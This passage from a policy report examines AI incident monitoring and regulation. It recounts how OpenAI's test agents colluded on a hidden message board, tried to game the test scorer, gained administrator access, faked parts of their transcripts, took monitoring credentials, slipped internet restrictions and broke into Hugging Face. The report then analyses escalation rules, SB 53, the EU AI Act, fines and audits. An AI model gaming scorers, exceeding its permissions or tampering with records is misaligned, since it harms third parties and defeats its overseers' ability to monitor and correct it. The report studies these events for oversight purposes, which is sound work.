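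The right alert level also depends on what an alert sets off. At the low level, staff check about 102 alerts to find one harmful session. At $50 a check, finding one costs about $5,100, which is cheap if the session could lead to a break-in. If every alert stopped an experiment at a cost of $100,000, stopping one harmful session would cost about $10 million. A developer should therefore set a low level for automated checks and higher levels for waking people up and for shutting things down.

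SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor, which covered the company's internal coding agents, monitored tens of millions of runs in five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal attempts to provoke it, and none at the highest level. That is at most one alert per 20,000 runs, or about seven a day, which a small team can handle.

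The figures don't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI's evidence is that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, but that doesn't account for any that both the monitor and employees missed.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking in its products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

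METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

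OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding agents and the largest training runs, and not on every test in which a model could use tools. The alerts before and after the attack came from ordinary security and reliability monitoring, which covers activity such as network traffic and account use.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed | Response |
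|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity around that time | None reported |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool, then on-call staff | Staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A shared internal service had failed under heavy use by agents | A monitoring alert, then staff, who found that agents had administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
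| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents made unusual use of internal accounts | A security tool | OpenAI began to stop the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials that agents had taken matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely |

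On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took another three days to find out that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, KQED notes, Hugging Face had detected and ended the intrusion by itself.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Staff investigated it and correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, where agents were using a message board. But no rule specified what should happen next. The staff on call judged that the test could continue, and a week later the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly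 describes a failure to act on several warnings.

False alarms do not seem to have been the main problem. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 6%. A monitor with the error rates from the earlier example would have raised 1,188 real alerts and about 19 false ones across these agents. When misbehaviour spreads from one agent to another, a sudden cluster of alerts is therefore much stronger evidence than any single alert, provided somebody looks at them together.

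OpenAI could also have identified in advance which agents to watch most closely. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. A developer could set a lower alert threshold for long runs on tasks that no model has solved.

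### Would the new monitor have stopped it?

OpenAI claims its current monitor would have detected the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often openly described what they were doing in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its methods with hindsight, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the claim. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming the claim was outside METR's remit.

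Paging staff earlier would have helped only if they had acted on the alert. Under the new rule, they would have to pause the activity unless they could show that the alert was false. In a hacking test, though, an agent that scans a network may be doing its task, so a tired engineer could still explain away a real alert. In its report, OpenAI promises a list of behaviours that require escalation, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, with a set response for each level of severity. Such a list could have settled the decision on 27 June in advance, but OpenAI was still developing it in August.

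A monitor that reads records of an agent's actions also depends on those records being accurate. The agents did extensive research into editing or faking their own transcripts. METR found that they had succeeded in altering or faking small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. These findings could both be true if METR and OpenAI looked at different records, but the reports do not make clear whether they did. The credentials that agents took on 19 July included some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

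There is good independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but most of what the public knows about how OpenAI handled the alerts comes from the company itself. METR's team, which included a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators had agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately on what it knew.

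### The pauses that followed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work separately and let some of it resume under new controls. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it.

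A developer can carry out a shutdown order only if it knows where all its models are running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running.

OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run. It also extended its monitor to all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This closed the gap that had let the ExploitGym agents go unnoticed, but the requirement did not cover less capable models.

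Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a broader pause, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India traces the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press connected it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

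If the first account is right, OpenAI went from a sign of trouble to a general pause in five days or less. It had taken almost eight weeks to stop the tests after its staff first saw agents on the internet without permission in May. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition outsiders can't check. At least some of the work must have resumed by 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

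### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

Under SB 53, reports of critical safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the usual 15-day deadline shrinks to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Legislature defined four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
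- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. This must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

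OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so the incident doesn't fit the first three kinds. The fourth kind doesn't require injury, and whether the incident fits it is less clear. The agents tried to deceive the test's scorer during an evaluation. But ExploitGym's developers, who were not part of OpenAI, built it to bring out hacking of assigned targets, and deceiving OpenAI was not part of the task. Read literally, the exemption for evaluations might therefore not apply.

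On the other side, OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, and a test's scorer may not count as one of the developer's controls. Someone would also have to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that the state had decided the incident did not meet the threshold. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is reasonable, because a state office could not do much with a report of every stolen password. But it does not explain which part of the definition the incident failed to meet, and this incident was unusual because the attackers were the company's own models.

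State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. In a joint statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), he and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws said that the agents' behaviour "should serve as a warning shot to us all". OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

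A reporting duty would not have made the Hugging Face attack public any sooner. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day, while the law would have given it until 4 August to report. The duty would matter more for a company that preferred to stay silent, or for warnings that come before any harm.

If the law had covered unauthorised internet access by an agent, its 15-day deadline would have required a report on the events of 26 May by 10 June, a month before the attack. But a report on the compromise that staff found on 5 July would not have been due until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. When agents can break into a company within days, a 15-day deadline is more useful for learning from incidents than for stopping them.

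### An escalation framework and ten incidents

The gap in SB 53 fits a pattern that researchers had described before the attack. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether rules for escalating AI incidents catch the cases they should. They first built their own framework, drawing on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as health and finance. They considered 27 possible factors and settled on eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

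1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. The incident is within the framework's scope, which may leave out military uses, for example.
3. It involves help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or loss of the developer's control. Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if no harm has occurred.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors judge them as a group.
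5. It has caused severe or catastrophic harm of a recognised kind.
6. Containing it requires cooperation between countries.
7. It has caused permanent damage with effects in other countries.
8. It is a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere.

The framework then gives one of three results: escalate, if countries need to coordinate a response; alert, if they need to share information or support; or discard. Gomez and colleagues worked through ten documented incidents, asking at which criterion each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They also varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

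| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Claude Code; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian-funded influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work |
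| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage, but had more trouble with harm that builds up. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm qualified for escalation once assessors treated many small cases as a group. But they report that neither reached the required severity in any single category of harm, and that the scale had no way to add up moderate harm across categories. The assessors' judgement therefore seems to have mattered more than the written criteria in these two cases.

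An incident rule can also miss a failure to act on an alert, as the school shooting shows. By this account, OpenAI's internal systems had flagged violent conversations with the user, but the company did not pass the warning on. The framework excludes the case because AI did not cause the shooting, even though a regulator of runtime monitors would want to know about the failure.

### Four reasons why rules miss incidents

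Gomez and colleagues conclude that four features of current rules, including the EU AI Act and SB 53, cause under-detection.

First, most triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see that its model has helped someone with a weapon but never learn what the person did next. The people who see the harm may not know that AI was involved. If the rule requires proof of both the harm and AI's involvement, nobody may be able to report. Gomez and colleagues therefore want a short list of events that always count. The Hugging Face attack happened after their study, but it would have met the third criterion as a loss of the developer's control.

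Rules also treat each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Each image might count as a minor or moderate incident, but together they were severe. An EU law on digital resilience in finance already requires firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to combine the unauthorised internet access in May with the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

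Some legal thresholds are too vague to test. The EU AI Act's include infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, which a developer can't easily recognise in its data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but so high that they exclude a breach that does serious but lesser harm to thousands of people.

Finally, the rules are written for incidents that have a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Counting this as an incident would keep the trigger permanently on, so it would provide no new information, but not counting it would leave out one of the most widespread risks.

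For such continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates when losses exceed a set limit. For AI, developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, since companies now measure similar things under different names. Developers would then measure the harms in each category continuously. They would have to file a report after a sudden rise above the usual rate, a sustained increase or a breach of a fixed limit.

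Chance would rarely set off such a trigger at this scale. If the expected number is 500,000 users and cases occur independently, random variation is only about 700 from week to week, so a rise of even 1%, or 5,000 people, would stand out. Measurement errors are a bigger problem. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the affected users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would report a rate of 0.17% when the true rate is 0.07%. If an update to the classifier raised its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, the reported rate would rise by about 12% even if the true rate stayed the same. Developers would need to check a sample of cases by hand and compare the old and new classifiers side by side.

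Choosing a baseline also means deciding how much harm to accept. If regulators start from today's rate, they treat half a million people a week as normal, and only an increase requires action. A fixed limit would avoid this, but someone has to choose it. Gomez and colleagues warn that without common standards, each developer will in effect set its own.

Their study is better evidence of how rules miss incidents than of how often they do. It covers only ten cases, which the researchers chose to represent particular risks, and other assessors might have judged them differently. The sample also includes hardly any minor, everyday failures, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a broader rule would cause. An agent that opens a forbidden web page has, in a small way, escaped its developer's control. If every such case required a report, the state office would face the same problem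 as the staff who read a monitor's alerts.

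## Enforcement: who can check, who can punish, and what has been done

A duty to report an incident or add a safeguard has little force unless somebody outside the company can discover a breach and punish it. The EU and three US states now have laws that allow this to some degree. Only the EU's law lets a public authority test a model or have it taken off the market.

### Powers, fines and dates

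| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand information | The European Commission | No general power; developers must send certain reports to the Office of Emergency Services | A new state office, which can add reporting duties by rule | No general power; developers must send certain reports to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
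| Who may test or audit | The Commission's AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Nobody | Nobody | A private auditor that the developer hires each year |
| Who may stop a release | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Nobody | Nobody, on safety grounds | Nobody, on safety grounds |
| Maximum fine | 3% of yearly sales | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
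| Starting date | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

None of the four laws requires a developer to get safety approval before a release. The table covers only the powers these laws create, and prosecutors keep any powers they have under other statutes.

Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online text of the EU AI Act, the Commission may demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

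Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer for new safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are worded as requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. If a developer offers safeguards of its own, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

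California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from each large developer's internal use of its models. The text in AGORA gives the office no power to see the tests behind a summary or to inspect anything. Only the attorney general can sue for a fine. Late changes to the bill included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

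New York's bill was weakened more before it became law. The version that went to the governor required outside audits, prohibited releases that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and allowed fines of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that it also gave the attorney general access to the unredacted version of a developer's safety plan. The final version has none of these provisions. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

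The final version creates a dedicated regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office. The statement has to contain only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the requirement is weaker than a licence. The penalty for operating without a filed statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The office's power to make rules may matter more, because the office could use it to require further information after an incident.

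Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026, while *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives 7 July.

### Breaking a framework and writing a weak one

All three state laws allow a fine for a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework, but none specifies how dangerous a model may become before safeguards are required. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and security. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A developer could be in breach for leaving out a subject, but probably not for making weak commitments on all ten.

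xAI's two frameworks illustrate the difference. The company released a coding model that was over its own limit on dishonesty in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. If a developer did the same today, the attorney general could at least argue that it had broken its framework. Under the framework xAI adopted in June 2026, which has no numerical limits, the same release would be very hard to challenge. The law therefore gives a company a reason to prefer the vaguer text.

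Higher fines for breaking a framework would strengthen developers' incentive to promise little in it, so a legislature that raises the fines also needs to set a minimum standard for what a framework must contain.

The state laws also prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could apply to a developer that presents a weak framework as strong protection, though it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

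Developers can also change their frameworks, but SB 53 requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, the law lets a company relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the new text three weeks later. It also doesn't require the justification to be convincing.

The EU can act against a weak framework because the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore follow its own framework exactly and still breach the Act. That would be harder to prove than a breach of a published limit, because the Commission would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

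### What the fines can deter

In the inspection models, a developer complies if the gain from a breach is smaller than the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment. The table applies this condition to a developer that would lose $100 million by delaying a release until its safeguards were ready. It counts only the fine and assumes that the developer gets the maximum.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
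|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, later violation | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 53 before the late changes | $10 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act before the final changes | $30 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU, developer with sales of $2 billion | $60 million | Even certainty is not enough |
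| EU, developer with sales of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 8.3% |

A company with sales of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The fines that legislators removed from the California and New York bills would not have been enough either. The EU's percentage-based fine works against a large company, but 3% of sales reaches $100 million only when sales exceed $3.3 billion, so it is a weak deterrent for a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells little.

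The 8.3% is the chance that the developer pays the maximum fine, so the Commission must notice the breach, build a case and win it. If it noticed 40% of breaches and imposed the maximum fine in a quarter of those cases, the chance would be 10%, just above the 8.3% needed. If it usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, $120 million, the chance of a fine would have to be above 83%.

State fines are per violation, and none of the three laws specifies how to count violations. Reaching $100 million would take 100 violations in California, or 34 in New York or Illinois. If a court counted each day of a breach as a separate violation, the total could become large after a few months.

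The calculation leaves out other consequences that may matter more than the fine. If a fifth of the $40 billion came from Europe and a withdrawal stopped all those sales for a month, the developer would lose about $670 million. A 15% chance of that loss would be enough to outweigh the gain. A company could lose customers or investors if an authority established that it had hidden a danger, and the harm would be greater if it was about to go public. A repeat offender faces the higher cap in New York and Illinois and probably closer scrutiny everywhere.

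A court order to stop a release would remove the company's gain from it. But SB 53 mentions injunctions only for employees who suffer retaliation, so a prosecutor who wanted to halt a release would have to rely on another law. The fines are also less effective than they look, because early release of an important model may be worth far more than $100 million, and a company may pay a fine only after years of appeals.

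A $1 million fine can still give a large developer a reason to publish a transparency report on time, because publishing one costs very little. Fines this small suit the paperwork that the state laws require, but they are much too low to enforce a promise to delay a release.

### The record up to December 2026

The Commission has been the most visible enforcer, though so far it has only asked questions. Its AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it sent them more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

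In early December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to Anthropic and OpenAI and was assessing the replies, so it had not yet fined either company over the incidents or opened a formal case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which quotes the spokesperson, also cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Some coverage already called the requests an investigation, including the headline of Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* and Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which relied on a Euronews report.

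The EU's commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, explained the second round of questions to journalists in Lisbon. She said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This limits the reporting duty, because developers can't report what they haven't noticed.

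Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents were running in tests. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as inadequate risk assessment during internal research, which would allow action over the developer's failure to contain the model. The courts have not yet ruled on any of these readings.

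An official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which may include companies that break safety promises no AI law enforces.

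Two public disputes have tested SB 53. The Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, but a watchdog group cannot sue for a fine. In September, California decided that the Hugging Face attack was not a reportable incident, which leaves little basis for fining OpenAI for failing to report it. The state may be doing more than it has made public, because an attorney general can investigate for a long time before announcing anything. Virkkunen said that several US states were investigating, but ECO doesn't report which states she meant or which laws they were using.

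The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Both summaries will be anonymous, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which developer was responsible. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record because their laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

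### Employees who report a breach

Employees can see what a developer does between its public reports, and they often understand it better than any inspector. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That clearly includes members of a safety team, but it may not include an engineer who happens to see an agent on the open internet. Legislators removed protection for contractors in late changes to the bill.

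The law also limits whom an employee can tell and still be protected. The list includes the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not the press or the state office that receives incident reports. Illinois adds its emergency agency to the list. New York's final text has no whistleblower section.

A Californian employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly strong position in court. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. But the available relief is limited to injunctions and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

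*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) is a somewhat overstated title. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, including for employees outside the narrow definition who report a violation of SB 53. But people who are unsure whether a law covers them are less likely to risk reporting.

Detection can depend heavily on how many people are protected. If 20 employees know about a breach and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64%. If only three of them feel protected and the others stay silent, the chance falls to 14%. Colleagues influence each other, so the real difference could be smaller or larger.

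### Auditors the developer pays

From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the law, prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed.

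The auditor has better access than under the other state laws and may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets and model weights, but they could make it hard to check a long record of agents' actions.

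The state sees less than the auditor. Under the same text, the developer sends the authorities a redacted copy of the audit report, and if they ask for access, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. If the redactions hide the evidence of a violation, the attorney general will have to get that evidence another way.

The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, so an auditor can report that a developer didn't run a test it had promised. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the test was good enough or the threshold low enough. A yearly audit also comes too late for most releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about seven months in 2026, so a single audit could have come after all three.

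Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Experts also move between companies and governments. Of the people who worked on a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. Strict independence rules will exclude some of the few people who can do the work, even though such moves are not evidence of bias.

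### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside experts work inside the company as embedded evaluators. OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Unlike yearly auditors, these evaluators could observe decisions as they happen. They could check whether a paused training run had stopped, or whether staff had explained away a bad test result.

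Their weakness is that they depend on the company's permission. METR's investigation after the Hugging Face attack, for example, did not cover how OpenAI had responded to the warnings, and in an earlier evaluation the company had a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

A written contract could make evaluators more independent by guaranteeing them access for a fixed period and the right to warn a regulator. Without these guarantees, a company can end the arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable. Embedded evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day.

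The AI Office does not depend on developers' permission, since a developer that refuses access risks a fine. On paper, this is the best combination of access and independence in any of the four laws. The office still needs staff who can interpret what they find, and a one-time evaluation would not let them observe everyday decisions.

### What a registry can do

New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. From these filings, the state learns which developers it regulates and whom to call after an incident, but nothing about their models. California has no such registration, but one of its new laws, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. This could help customers and regulators exclude auditors who are too close to the industry.

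The registries will also help fund enforcement. New York and Illinois will divide the cost of administering their laws among the large developers, so the regulators won't depend only on the general state budget. In Lukyanov's model, firms start to ignore an inspector once they suspect that it lacks capacity, so reliable funding may improve compliance more than a small increase in the fine.

### California's proposed shutdown power

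On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts he had convened in September. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them set their own. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor's announcement, published by Random Lengths News, also proposes a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

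These proposals would address both the weak frameworks and the lack of testing under SB 53. A shutdown power would also apply to a model that is already running. A power to block releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the model behind most of it was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

An emergency power needs its own trigger, and the announcement does not specify one. If officials must prove imminent deaths, they may act too late. If a suspicious alert is enough, a false alarm could shut down a service that hospitals and businesses rely on. The order would also have to reach every copy of the model. OpenAI missed a running version of its own research model in July, and a state office would know far less about where a company's models were.

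Baseline standards could also become outdated quickly. Developers have seen biology tests lose much of their value within months, while a legislature may take years to change a rule. An agency that could update the tests without a new law would keep up better, but companies would then have to comply with standards that officials could change at short notice. The cap on self-improvement would also be hard to enforce, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a company's progress comes from automated research.

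### The federal bill Anthropic supports

Anthropic is lobbying for a federal bill that would let the government block a release if a model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on a report by Politico, the procedure would work as follows:

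1. An independent evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce periodically examines the company and its models. The company may pay the evaluator if this does not affect the evaluator's independence.
2. If the evaluator finds that such a disaster may be about to happen, it must notify the department within 72 hours.
3. The department takes the evidence to a federal judge in Washington.
4. The judge decides whether to halt the release.

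Under the bill, an outside evaluator's finding could lead to an order to stop, which no US law in the table provides for. The order could come before any harm occurred. A judge would also protect companies from an official who wanted to block a release for political reasons.

The procedure could be too slow for an emergency. The Hugging Face attack took place over three days, so an evaluator could have met the 72-hour deadline after the attack ended, and the department would still have had to go to court. The attack also caused no known damage near $1 billion. A bill limited to blocking releases would do little about a model the company is only testing. For an ordinary release planned weeks ahead, 72 hours is much less of a problem.

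Evaluators also have a reason not to warn the department, because a warning could lead to a court case against the company that pays them. Registration could counter this pressure if the department removed evaluators that missed obvious dangers, or if it assigned evaluators to companies itself.

The bill would make the Commerce Department the only agency able to seek a halt. That would spare developers conflicting orders, but if the clause also binds the states, it would prevent California from using part of the emergency power it is considering. Much would then depend on whether one federal department was willing to act. Anthropic says it has argued for these policies since June and that Congress should adopt them. Anthropic would itself have to obey the law, which counts in its favour, but it also has an interest in a high threshold and a single regulator.

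Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further, proposing a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence. This would give managers a stronger reason to comply than a fine does, because they can pay a fine with shareholders' money but would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. It would also make the definition of superintelligence extremely important, and developers and their critics already disagree over much narrower thresholds.

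### The voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

An accord can take effect faster than legislation and can establish practices that a later law makes compulsory, as happened with safety frameworks. The accord also includes Meta and xAI, whose frameworks scored well below those of OpenAI and Anthropic in SaferAI's comparison. But the companies have already rewritten voluntary commitments. An auditor under the accord can tell a board that the company has failed to meet its standards, but the board doesn't have to act.

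### The case for leaving the standards open

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point. Like Dean Ball, it argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and it adds that a transparency law holds each developer to its own safety commitments.

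*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that governments have to choose between acting before they understand the risks and waiting until it may be too late. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, the law trusts them to design their own safety measures and gives public bodies the task of verifying their claims.

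California has built almost no means of verification. Ziosi and her co-authors want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure it learns of serious incidents. They also leave open how detailed a framework must be, which lets California address vague frameworks without choosing the thresholds itself.

The argument for flexibility is convincing for capability thresholds, because nobody yet knows the right score on most tests, but it does not justify low fines or weak inspection powers. The pace of technological change has no bearing on whether a $1 million fine is enough to deter a company with $40 billion in sales. A state could let each developer choose its own thresholds and still give an inspector access to the test results, set fines as a share of sales, and prohibit a release that breaks the developer's published rule.

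## What older threshold regimes show

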